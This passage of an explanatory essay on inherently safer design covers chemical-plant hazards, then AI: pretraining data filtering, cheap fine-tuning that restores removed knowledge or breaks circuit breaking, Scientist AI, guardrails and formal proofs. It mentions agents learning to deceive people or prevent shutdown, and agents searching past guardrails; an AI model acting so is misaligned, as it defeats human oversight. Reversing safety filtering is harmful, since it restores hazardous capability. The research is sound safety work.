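Gas companies knew that carbon monoxide was poisonous long before they removed it from the supply, but they had no cheaper gas to switch to. Android's programmers could write applications in Java, but some of their code has to control hardware directly, and for that they needed a memory-safe language suited to low-level work. Rust, a language of this kind, had its first stable release in 2015. In both cases, people understood the hazard for decades before they had a practical way to remove it.

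An alternative that works in a laboratory may not be ready for a factory. When the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote its chemical accident rules in 1996, some commenters asked it to require companies to search for inherently safer processes. The agency refused. It did not think such searches would add much, and it noted that plants could already make effective changes without "completely new and unproven process technologies" (reprinted by AIChE).

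A designer may also know of a good alternative but lack the authority to adopt it. A water company that disinfects with chlorine gas can eliminate the chlorine tank at its waterworks by buying bleach instead. But it has no authority over the bleach factory, which still needs chlorine. The company can remove only the hazard on its own site, and the switch may or may not reduce the total danger.

Dalzell and Willing argue that a simpler, stronger plant could pay for itself by needing fewer protective systems. But clients, certifiers and regulators tend to expect the usual fire protection and pressure relief anyway. The designer then has to justify the cost of removing the hazard on top of the cost of guarding against it, so a design that should have saved money looks like an added expense.

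### Checking that the hazard is gone

An engineer can confirm that a design removes some hazards by comparing the highest pressure the source can produce with the highest pressure the equipment can withstand. For example, AIChE recommends heating a distillation column with a medium too cool to burst it, even if the cooling at the top fails. It also recommends pumps whose maximum pressure is below what the pipes and vessels downstream can withstand.

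These designs are easy to check but not very hard to undo. A maintenance crew that wants more flow might fit a larger impeller (the rotating part of the pump) and push the pressure above the limit without visibly changing the pipework. Rating the pipes for a much higher pressure than any likely pump could produce would be harder to undo.

Retired equipment needs more care because a drained vessel looks the same as a full one. AIChE advises plants to disconnect the equipment mechanically and electrically from everything still in use, vent and purge it, and record its exact state. Without that record, people who later dismantle or restart the equipment have to guess what is inside.

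### Removing hazards from a working plant

Hazards can still be addressed once a plant is running, although changes cost more by then. The AIChE article, written by engineers from a safety consultancy, gives examples.

Besides the switch from chlorine to bleach, another example is moving electrical switchgear out of an area where flammable vapour might collect. The switchgear can then no longer ignite the vapour, and it doesn't need a special enclosure, so the safer arrangement is also cheaper. Another plant had leaking sampling valves and installed a closed loop for taking samples. This is a smaller gain because the loop still carries the same liquid, but operators handle the valve less and have fewer chances to cause a leak.

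A later change can cost less than a slightly earlier one. Refineries shut down at intervals for major maintenance, known as a *turnaround*. Because the process has already stopped and the pipes are empty, replacing a section costs far less than it would have a month before. A hazard that was too expensive to remove while the refinery was running can be affordable to remove during the few weeks of a turnaround.

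Companies can miss these chances. In 2012 a corroded pipe failed at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and caused a fire. Edwards and colleagues quote the US Chemical Safety Board, which blamed corrosion caused by sulphur and an inherently unsafe choice of pipe material. A more resistant material would have greatly reduced that hazard. The investigators found that Chevron "did not regularly or rigorously apply inherently safer technology" in its hazard analyses, reviews of changes, incident investigations or turnarounds, all occasions when someone could have questioned the choice of pipe.

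### When the law requires firms to consider safer alternatives

AIChE lists New Jersey and Contra Costa County among the places in the United States that require reviews of inherently safer design for processes handling certain hazardous substances. The Richmond refinery is in Contra Costa County, in a city whose ordinance is modelled on the county's. When the pipe failed, the law there already required companies to consider inherently safer systems.

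The fire shows how a company can have a legal duty to look for alternatives and still not look very hard. A company can also look hard, write down why each alternative is impractical, and build what it was going to build anyway. But one fire can't show that the duty is useless, since nobody knows how many other pipes companies replaced because of it. There is little good evidence on how often these reviews have changed a design.

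In Britain, an offshore operator must submit a safety case to get permission to operate. According to Edwards and colleagues, the regulator's guidance says the safety case should explain how inherently safer concepts shaped the design decisions. This comes at a better time than a review of an existing plant. But Dalzell and Willing feared that "proving the design was safe" would become another exercise in compliance, and that companies would support inherent safety in name only if it were one more requirement on a long list.

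The EPA has changed its mind repeatedly about a national duty:

| Year | The EPA's position on analysing safer alternatives |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Declined to require it |
| 2017 | Required it of chemical, paper, petroleum and coal-product manufacturers |
| 2019 | Repealed the requirement |
| 2024 | Restored it in a stronger form for petroleum, coal-product and chemical manufacturers |
| 2026 | Proposed to require it only for new processes |

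EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019) justified the repeal on the grounds that the agency could do more good by getting a subset of facilities to comply with existing rules.

The 2024 rule covers processes in Program 3, the EPA's most demanding tier. According to the American law firm Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), companies must analyse safer alternatives at least every five years, and a smaller group must also adopt at least one inherently safer design, passive measure, or combination of active and procedural measures. This group includes refineries that use highly toxic hydrofluoric acid as a catalyst to make high-octane petrol. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) describes a slightly weaker duty, in which the plant must assess whether an inherently safer design is practicable but need only adopt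 a passive measure or an equivalent. On either reading, a refinery could keep all its acid if it added a barrier, or more alarms and training.

No company has yet had to comply with the national duty. *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, notes that the 2019 repeal came before the 2017 rule's deadlines, and that the 2024 rule gives companies until 10 May 2027. That deadline may never take effect, because on 24 February 2026 the EPA proposed to drop the duty for existing processes and require one initial analysis for each new Program 3 process, in any industry. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* reports about 31,000 public comments by the close of the comment period in May, and forecasts a final rule in late 2026. The EPA had not issued one by early October. It estimates that its changes, which also cover audits,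 public information and much else, would save companies more than $230 million a year.

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) says the agency wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that the rules have reduced accidents or would reduce them. The duty to analyse safer alternatives could not have produced such data, because no company has yet had to comply with it. The campaign group Earthjustice disagrees with the agency, arguing that the record behind the 2024 rule shows it would save lives.

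The EPA also points out that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the 2024 rule, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*. This 45 per cent fall happened without a national duty to consider alternatives. But yearly accident counts are a poor measure of the benefit of removing a hazard. Removing a large store of toxic gas mainly prevents a very rare disaster, and a disaster that happens once in fifty years hardly affects the count for any one decade.

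The agency's best argument for covering only new processes is its long-held view that companies should look for safer alternatives during design, and the timing problem supports that view. But such a rule would reach existing plants only as companies replaced their processes. If they replaced 2 per cent each year, the rule would have reached less than a fifth of processes after ten years. Android's memory errors fell quickly even though Google changed mainly the new code, because people kept finding and fixing flaws in the old code. A tank of hydrofluoric acid, by contrast, stays just as toxic as it ages, while the valves and alarms around it wear out.

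## When does removing one hazard create or move another?

A refinery that gave up hydrofluoric acid would need another catalyst. The usual alternative, sulphuric acid, burns skin but is much less likely to form a toxic cloud if it leaks. However, the process uses it up far faster, so unless the refinery built a plant to regenerate it, more lorries or trains would have to carry acid in and out. The refinery's neighbours would be safer, but more acid would pass the homes of people along the route.

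Removing a hazard can improve safety less than expected in three ways: the substitute can have its own hazard, the danger can move to other people or places, or the system can lose something that protected people. The case for removal is compatible with all three because it applies only to the named hazard.

### Refrigerants

Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or light hydrocarbons. As Hendershot notes, ammonia is toxic and flammable, sulphur dioxide is toxic and corrosive, and the hydrocarbons burn. In the 1930s manufacturers began to replace these with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which don't burn and are not very toxic. A leaking refrigerator could no longer poison a household, and this protection didn't depend on maintenance.

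CFCs were safe indoors because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this mechanism in 1974, about forty years after CFCs came into use in home kitchens. Governments began to restrict CFCs worldwide under the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

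Many manufacturers then turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer. But they are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, long a standard refrigerant, warms the climate roughly 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Scientists already knew that gases of this kind trap heat, so this trade-off was largely foreseeable. The United States is still debating how fast to phase HFCs out. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule*, the EPA relaxed its 2023 limits in May 2026 and gave companies more time to comply.

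Some manufacturers have gone back to a flammable gas, but in much smaller amounts. Hendershot describes home refrigerators that need as little as 120 grams of isobutane, which makes about 50 litres of gas. That would be 0.2 per cent of the air in a 25-cubic-metre kitchen if it spread evenly, and isobutane burns only at concentrations of about 1.8 per cent or more. The gas could still catch fire near the leak before it spread, but 120 grams is close to Kletz's target of using so little that a leak hardly matters.

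### Smaller stocks and more deliveries

A plant that keeps less of a toxic liquid can release less of it at once, but it may need more deliveries. The National Academies point out that extra deliveries can increase the risk along the route, where emergency services are likely to have fewer resources than those near a chemical plant.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose a plant uses 1,000 tonnes a year and a road tanker carries at most 20. Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the storage tank loses everything in it. Each delivery has a 1 in 100,000 chance of spilling one tonne, on the road or while someone connects the hose. If the tank holds Q tonnes and there are n deliveries a year, the average release in tonnes a year is

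Q/10,000 + n/100,000

| Stock | Deliveries a year | Average release from the tank | Average release from deliveries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 50 | 10 kg | 0.5 kg | 10.5 kg |
| 20 tonnes | 50 | 2 kg | 0.5 kg | 2.5 kg |
| 10 tonnes | 100 | 1 kg | 1 kg | 2 kg |
| 5 tonnes | 200 | 0.5 kg | 2 kg | 2.5 kg |
| 1 tonne | 1,000 | 0.1 kg | 10 kg | 10.1 kg |

Cutting the stock from 100 tonnes to 20 adds no deliveries, because the same total still arrives in full tankers. Below 20 tonnes, each load has to be smaller, and the number of deliveries, n, becomes 1,000/Q. The total risk is lowest at 10 tonnes, where the tank and the deliveries contribute equally, and further cuts raise it. Crashes that destroy a whole tanker would hardly change this result, because halving the load doubles the number of trips but halves the amount lost in each crash.

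The largest and smallest stocks have almost the same average but, like Marais's two lotteries, they are not equivalent, because only the 100-tonne tank can release 100 tonnes in one accident. They also put different people at risk, since the large tank mainly endangers the plant's neighbours, while deliveries spread the danger along the road.

Splitting a stock of hazardous material can move risk from one neighbour to another. In an exercise from Sandia National Laboratories, one person wants a single large tank and another wants two small ones, because the worst accident would then be half as serious. A distant house that a large release could reach might be out of range of a small one. But a house beside the tanks is in range either way, and its chance of exposure roughly doubles with two tanks that could fail. Sandia also lists paying another company to do the dangerous work as a way to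 eliminate a hazard, but labels it a risk transfer.

### When the hazard also protects people

Air bags inflate with enough force to injure people. After carmakers introduced them widely, some children and small adults died in collisions that would probably not have hurt them seriously without an air bag. One early response was to let owners disarm their air bags. Hendershot calls this an inherent measure because it eliminates the hazard, but it also leaves occupants without an air bag in a serious crash. Manufacturers later made air bags that inflate less forcefully, which reduced the danger and kept the protection.

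A stock of toxic material can also protect people, because it lets one part of a plant keep running steadily while another stops. Without that stock, operators have to start and stop the equipment more often, which is when accidents are most likely. This was one of the difficulties at the plant in Institute, West Virginia, where Union Carbide also stored methyl isocyanate (MIC), the chemical released at Bhopal.

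### Methyl isocyanate at Institute

In 2008, when Bayer CropScience owned the plant, an explosion there killed two workers. Debris hit the shield around a tank of MIC. The tank was undamaged, but Congress had the US Chemical Safety Board seek a study of whether the plant could use less MIC or none. The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, published it in 2012. Its committee compared four options:

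1. Keep the existing process.
2. Make the pesticides without MIC.
3. Make MIC as a gas and use it immediately, so that the plant stores none.
4. Keep using MIC, but rearrange the equipment to store less.

The plant had already tried the second option, making carbaryl, its first pesticide of this type, without MIC until 1977. That process was corrosive, wasted more material and polluted heavily, and new air and water laws pressed Union Carbide to change it. In 1978 the company switched to a process that used MIC, and carbaryl became the plant's largest use of the chemical. The National Academies don't conclude that the switch was a mistake. It may have reduced the total risk, depending on how much harm the pollution did and how likely a large MIC release was.

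DuPont had adopted the third option at La Porte, Texas. It used to buy MIC from Institute, but restrictions on transporting the chemical after Bhopal led it to make its own, with only a few pounds in the process at any time. At Institute the difficulty was purity, because the plant also made aldicarb, a highly toxic pesticide that had to coat granules cleanly. Less pure MIC could leave more poisonous dust for people to breathe, and purifying it first would have meant storing some of it again. Other hazards remained at La Porte, where a leak of methyl mercaptan, another toxic chemical used to make the plant's MIC-based insecticide, killed four workers in 2014.

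The fourth option would have meant more starts and stops, and the 2008 explosion happened during a start-up. The plant made MIC for most of the year, but some of its pesticides needed it for only four or five months, so the plant kept up to 200,000 pounds (91 tonnes) in stock. An earlier owner, Rhône-Poulenc, had considered giving each of the four pesticide lines its own small MIC unit. Each unit would have held less, but an accident could have happened in four places instead of one, and the company decided against the idea.

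### How the committee weighed the options

The committee listed 15 attributes and marked which options did best on each. The existing process was best or joint best on 11, including cost, yield, purity and experience. It was not best on any of the three that concerned harm from MIC or acceptance by the community. Counting marks would favour the existing process, but it would treat a slightly better yield as being as important as preventing a disaster.

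As one alternative, the National Academies suggest *multi-attribute utility*, which in its simplest form scores each option as

U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + … + kₙUₙ

Each U on the right is the option's score on one attribute, and each k is the weight one person gives that attribute. Suppose the existing process scores 1 for cost and 0 for avoiding a disaster, while immediate use scores 0.3 and 0.9. An owner who weights avoiding a disaster at 0.3 and cost at 0.7 gets totals of 0.70 and 0.48, and keeps the existing process. A neighbour who weights them at 0.8 and 0.2 gets 0.20 and 0.78, and prefers the change. The preference switches when the weight on avoiding a disaster is about 0.44, so the two can see exactly what they disagree about, though they can't use the method to decide whose weight is right.

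The committee, whose task did not include choosing the best process, found that Bayer and the earlier owners had reduced some of the risk from MIC but had never systematically assessed inherently safer processes. When Bayer compared ways of making MIC in 2010, three yes-or-no questions were crucial: whether a process needed new equipment, more research or a new EPA registration. Every alternative needed all three, while the existing process needed none. The comparison left out how much MIC the plant would have to store under each process and the chance of a release into the community, both of which seem necessary to identify the safer process.

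Bayer had already announced in August 2009 that it would cut its maximum stock of MIC to 40,000 pounds (18 tonnes) and stop storing the chemical above ground, as part of a $25 million project. For comparison, the tank at Bhopal held 41 tonnes. The committee found no specific analysis behind the new limit and asked why it was not 30,000 or 60,000 pounds.

The plant never restarted MIC production. In 2010 Bayer announced that it would phase out aldicarb because of an EPA decision, and in January 2011 it decided to stop making MIC by 2012. Residents sued in February, and a court halted the restart. On 18 March, according to the National Academies, Bayer gave up on restarting because the delays would make it miss the growing season. Bayer therefore eliminated MIC because of a lawsuit and a shrinking market, not because it had compared designs. Some of the hazard may have moved to suppliers, since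 Bayer went on making two other pesticides from purchased ingredients that are normally made with MIC.

### Comparing removal with control

A fair comparison has to name every hazard and everyone who might be harmed, before and after the change. Hendershot says that designers who find a way to remove a hazard should ask whether the change creates new hazards or makes others worse. He describes a plant where a pipe burst because water had got into heated chemical waste and set off a reaction nobody knew about. The investigators removed water from as many vessels as they could. The plant then had to dispose of watery waste that it used to recycle, but the investigators judged this the smaller problem.

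The comparison also has to cover the whole lifecycle. Sandia's list includes manufacture, transport, storage, use and disposal, so a factory that buys a safer material should count the risks at the supplier's plant. The estimated cost of controlling a hazard should include decades of tests and repairs, and the estimated benefit should allow for some of that work being missed.

British law has a test for what to do with the result, which asks whether a risk is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). The test goes back to Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In figures, the employer must adopt the measure unless

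cost > d × expected harm avoided

where d is a disproportion factor greater than 1. British practice often uses values between about 2 and 10, with higher values for greater risks.

Whether an analyst accounts for the decay of safeguards can decide the outcome of this test. In the earlier model, decaying safeguards led to 0.009 expected accidents over 20 years, and removal with yearly inspection led to 0.001. If an accident would do £1 billion of harm, removal avoids £8 million of expected harm. With d set at 3, the company has to remove the hazard unless removal costs more than £24 million beyond what it saves in upkeep. But an analyst who assumes that the safeguards will stay as good as new expects only 0.0002 accidents with them, fewer than with removal, and so would reject removal even if it were free.

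The order of preference in engineering standards has no such formula. *Navigating the "Safety Hierarchy"*, an In Compliance article whose author has helped to defend the guards on chain saws, objects that the order gives no criteria for when a design change costs too much or spoils the product. One of its examples is the green transformer boxes in American back gardens. Their makers can't remove the high voltage, because it is what the boxes are for, and can't seal them, because crews need to make repairs. A second example supports this objection less well. Pilot lights in gas water heaters were igniting vapour from spilled petrol, and the industry first responded with warning labels. Four years later it decided to enclose the pilot light and raise it off the floor as well, although the order of preference would have recommended a design change first.

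ALARP only partly resolves this complaint, because someone still has to choose d, put a price on a death, and estimate the chance of an accident that may never have happened.

### Hydrogen fluoride in oil refining

American refiners and environmental groups disagree about that kind of accident. Hydrogen fluoride (HF), also called hydrofluoric acid, catalyses a refinery process called *alkylation*. Guillén (2025), in *EPA rejects request to ban toxic chemical at oil refineries*, reports that around a quarter of US refineries use HF. E&E News' *Potentially lethal chemical takes center stage in EPA reg fight* puts the number at about 45, which would be closer to a third.

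In February 2025 the Clean Air Council, Communities for a Better Environment and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) submitted the *Petition to Prohibit the Use of Hydrogen Fluoride in Domestic Oil Refining* (2025). They argued that hydrogen fluoride (HF) poses an unreasonable risk to health and the environment. According to EPA (2025), they included the trains and lorries that supply the refineries as well as the hazard on site.

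Most US refineries already operate without HF, which supports the groups' argument that alternatives exist. Sulphuric acid is a well-established one, and in 2021 Chevron converted an HF unit in Salt Lake City to a newer catalyst, a salt that is liquid at low temperatures.

Two trade associations, the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM) and the American Petroleum Institute (API), opposed the petition in comments to the EPA. They called it legally and factually flawed, and said the product of alkylation is necessary for cleaner petrol and for aviation fuel. They added that even if the EPA found an unreasonable risk, it could not go straight to a ban. AFPM also says that without HF, refineries could not make enough petrol for American drivers. That argument is more convincing against a sudden ban than a gradual one, because existing units can't simply switch acids and rebuilding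 them is expensive.

The industry also cites its safety record. When the EPA issued its 2024 accident rule, AFPM objected that the rule singled out HF despite refiners' "long record of safely managing HF operations". But a good record, like the EPA's accident counts, is weak evidence about the risk of very rare disasters.

Both sides can cite the 2019 explosion at a refinery in Philadelphia. Operators quickly moved most of the acid to a separate drum, and nobody died. But more than two tonnes escaped, according to the Chemical Safety Board. Water cannons meant to absorb the acid were one of the main safeguards, but the accident disabled their remote controls, and about 40 minutes passed before a worker could start a pump by hand.

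The EPA denied the petition on 12 May 2025, and the groups sued in July. The court must decide for itself whether the risk is unreasonable. Unlike ALARP, the Toxic Substances Control Act excludes cost from that decision and allows it to be considered only when the EPA chooses restrictions. If the court finds an unreasonable risk, it must order the agency to begin making a rule. The groups were still pursuing the case in July 2026, when they filed NRDC's *Second Amended Complaint* (2026). Meanwhile, the EPA's February 2026 proposal would end the national requirement that existing refineries analyse alternatives to HF.

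## How much of an AI system's risk can be removed by design?

Developers of an AI system can rarely locate a hazard as easily as refiners can locate their tanks of hydrogen fluoride. In *machine learning*, a program adjusts a large set of numbers, its *parameters*, until its output fits a collection of examples. The finished set of numbers is the *model*, and anything useful or dangerous about it is spread through the same numbers.

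In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) made an early attempt to say what inherently safe design could mean for such a program. They meant eliminating a hazard entirely, as in an airship that doesn't use hydrogen. Their hazard was a model that relies on quirks of its training examples, which may not hold in the outside world. To exclude it, they proposed using models that people can read and leaving out any input that is not causally related to the outcome.

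A medical case shows how such a quirk could hurt people. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes several models that researchers trained in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthmatic patients in the hospital's records did die less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home might have sent away the patients who most needed treatment. The researchers caught the mistake because they could read this model's rules. They decided not to use a more accurate neural network on patients because it might have learned similar rules that nobody could see.

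Readable models have done well where a decision depends on a short list of facts. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) describes a few rules about age, sex and previous offences that predict re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use and that can draw on more than a hundred items. The causal half of the proposal has been harder to carry out. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) published a method designed to keep only the patterns that hold across several datasets. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested it alongside several rivals and found that none clearly beat ordinary training done carefully.

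Neither idea transfers easily to the large language models behind today's chatbots, which have billions of parameters and take in text instead of a list of named facts. Researchers have built tools for looking inside these models, but Varshney and Alemzadeh had ruled out explanations made after the fact, because such an explanation is not the rule the model uses. Current attempts to design risk out of large models therefore focus on the text a model learns from, whether the system pursues goals, and what engineers can prove about its behaviour.

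### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Most of the information in a language model comes from *pretraining*, when the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of documents. If none of the documents explains how to make a virus spread more easily, the model should lack that information.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used another model to extract a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on biology relevant to weapons. They then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the total. In the strict version, they removed every flagged document. In a milder version, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents for the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless.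 The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent, compared with 25 for guessing, so the team removed questions that models could answer from the choices alone. On a version that hides the choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

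The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models were still resistant when the test ended, after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of text on the forbidden subject.

In a second test, more relevant to the argument about decay, the team took models protected by *circuit breaking*, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, and fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text. The protection quickly stopped working, although nothing in the text was about biological weapons. The filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after training on the same text, and filtering keeps working until someone supplies the missing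 facts. A company that adapts a circuit-broken model to its own documents could therefore destroy the protection without meaning to.

The missing facts are easy to supply, however. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models answered well. Those with circuit breaking mostly resisted using the abstracts, but no model resisted the combination of fine-tuning and a supplied passage. Filtering had removed the hazard of a model knowing the facts, but not the hazard of it using them when supplied. The team points out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without the model's help, which limits how much risk the remaining hazard adds.

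### The cost of putting the knowledge back

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made the filters more precise by removing single words and phrases instead of whole documents. This matters because a harmless document can contain a few harmful phrases, and models learn from even small fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Rathi and Radford tested their method by filtering out medical content as a stand-in for dangerous content. They used a tool for looking inside models to find the medical words their filter would learn from, so an after-the-fact explanation of one model helped to design another.

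The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. Filtering whole documents gave a factor of about 30 instead of 7,000. Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models.

But a model that learned little in pretraining can still learn quickly afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also removed medical documents, and found that a model of about a billion parameters then needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one. In a stronger treatment, they followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This raised the figure to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many.

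That is still only about 0.01 per cent of the roughly 20 billion tokens in the model's pretraining. The count is much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model could, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their model could answer questions. A model may pick up the style and vocabulary of medical articles well before it acquires much medical knowledge. Even so, anyone quoting the larger figure as a general measure of durability should know about the smaller one.

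More aggressive treatment of the training data does not always help. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models on documents full of false biology, hoping to obscure the truth. This often raised the models' scores, perhaps because they learned enough vocabulary from the documents to guess well.

Restoring the lost performance also costs little money. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, which biologists use to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predictions about viruses but hardly affected their other predictions. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters,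 this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 in computing, if the attacker already had suitable text. Getting that text may be the real obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues say that the questions and documents they relied on cost more than $200,000 to create, and that a collection of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. This obstacle doesn't exist for viral proteins, because their sequences are in public databases.

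Filtering viral proteins out of a model's training data eliminates a hazard in a way that is easy to reverse. Putting carbon monoxide back into Britain's household gas would have meant rebuilding gasworks, while training a model on the missing proteins costs less than a pair of shoes. Filtering withstands neglect and ordinary use, which most safeguards do not, but it can be undone by anyone who deliberately spends that small amount.

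Filtering also works badly when a danger is discovered late. If a developer learns after pretraining that a subject is dangerous, the only way to leave it out is to train the model again.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) offer a partial way round this. They add a small removable module to the model for each sensitive subject, and train the model so that much of what it learns about a subject, such as virology, is stored in that subject's module. Removing the virology module leaves a model much like one trained without the virology papers. This worked at every size they tried, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and one training run produced versions of the model that would otherwise have needed five runs. The developer must still name the subjects in advance, but can decide later which modules to remove.

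Removing modules also works better than filtering when labelling is poor. When only half the documents had labels, a model with its modules removed performed as well on the excluded subjects as an ordinary model does after 60 per cent of its training, compared with 85 per cent for a filtered model.

Whether this counts as elimination depends on what the developer does with the module. If the developer deletes it and publishes the rest, the published copy mostly lacks the hazard. But the hazard remains if the developer keeps the module and switches it on for approved customers, like chlorine in a tank with a closed valve. Safety then depends on the system that decides who is approved.

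### Systems that predict but do not pursue goals

An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. Some AI researchers fear that an agent trained to reach its goal may learn to deceive people or prevent them from switching it off, because both can help it succeed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes leaving out the goals and building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act.

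Their design has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other weighs those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If a doctor asks whether a new drug will damage a patient's liver, the system might answer "30 per cent", and it would have no preference about what the doctor did next.

If it worked, this design would be elimination in the strict sense, because it would remove the hazard of a system having goals of its own. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it, with about $30 million. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that he had become much more optimistic about finding a technical solution. That is a founder's opinion, not a test result, and the 2025 paper only sets out a research plan.

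The design has two weaknesses that better engineering might not fix. First, many customers want an agent that books the flight or repairs the code, rather than software that estimates the chance that a repair would work. Second, anyone can build an agent around a good predictor. A short program could query the predictor for the action most likely to raise a company's profits, carry out that action, feed back the result, and repeat. The combined system would have goals even though the predictor had none, so the hazard would return without any change to the model.

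Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a *guardrail*, which estimates the chance that another system's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. In an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and others worked out mathematical bounds for such guardrails and tested them on a toy gambling problem in which some choices set off an explosion.

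A guardrail may be very useful, but it is a safeguard, since the agent and its goals are still there. It therefore has a probability of failure on demand. Suppose it misses one harmful action in 1,000. If the agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent

A gas valve with the same failure probability would be excellent because gas leaks perhaps once in ten years, but an agent might propose thousands of actions in a day. The calculation also assumes that the guardrail's misses are random, whereas an agent that keeps looking for a way past the guardrail would tend to find one.

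### Proving limits on behaviour

Engineers can rule out a burst pipe by choosing a pump that can't exceed the pipe's pressure rating. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get a similar assurance for AI. It requires a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

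A water tank shows how the parts fit together. The tank is 10 metres deep, and a controller checks the level every hour and closes the inlet if the water is above 8 metres. In the world model, the level rises by at most 1 metre an hour. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. The controller leaves the inlet open only if the water is at 8 metres or below, so the water can reach at most 9 metres before the next check, when the controller would close the inlet. The tank therefore can't overflow, and anyone can check the proof in a minute.

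If a storm raises the inflow to 3 metres an hour, the water could reach 11 metres and overflow the tank. The proof is still valid, but it assumed less rain.

The main objection to applying the scheme to the dangers people worry about most is that a proof applies to symbols, so its conclusions are only as good as the match between those symbols and the physical world. Andrew Dickson makes this argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Nobody has a mathematical model of the human body that could prove a new molecule harmless, or the measurements such a model would need. Supporters can reply that a rough model with cautious assumptions is better than none, and that Dalrymple and colleagues allow for different levels of rigour. This is fair, but an approximate guarantee gives up some of the certainty that made the idea attractive.

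Proofs have worked well for software, where the "world" is also mathematical. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues ran randomly generated tests on a range of compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine to run. They found wrong translations in every compiler except the then-current version of CompCert, despite spending six years of computing time on it. CompCert's developers had proved most of it correct, and the faults Yang and colleagues had found in an earlier version were in a part that the proof didn't cover.

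Proofs about neural networks have so far covered networks much smaller than a chatbot needs. In a well-known 2017 result, Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, for avoiding collisions between aircraft.

A more promising approach is to verify what an AI model produces instead of the model itself. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for a program to meet each one, with a proof that it did. Success rates ranged from 27 per cent in the proof language Lean to 82 per cent in Dafny. A failed attempt does little harm, because the proof checker rejects it. For a program whose job can be fully specified, this approach could remove a whole class of errors, however untrustworthy the model is. It offers much less for an AI system that gives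 medical advice, because nobody can write down what counts as a correct conversation.

### When the ability is both product and hazard

The table judges the three approaches by the conditions for removing a hazard at the design stage.

| Condition | Leave knowledge out | Leave goals out | Prove limits |
|---|---|---|---|
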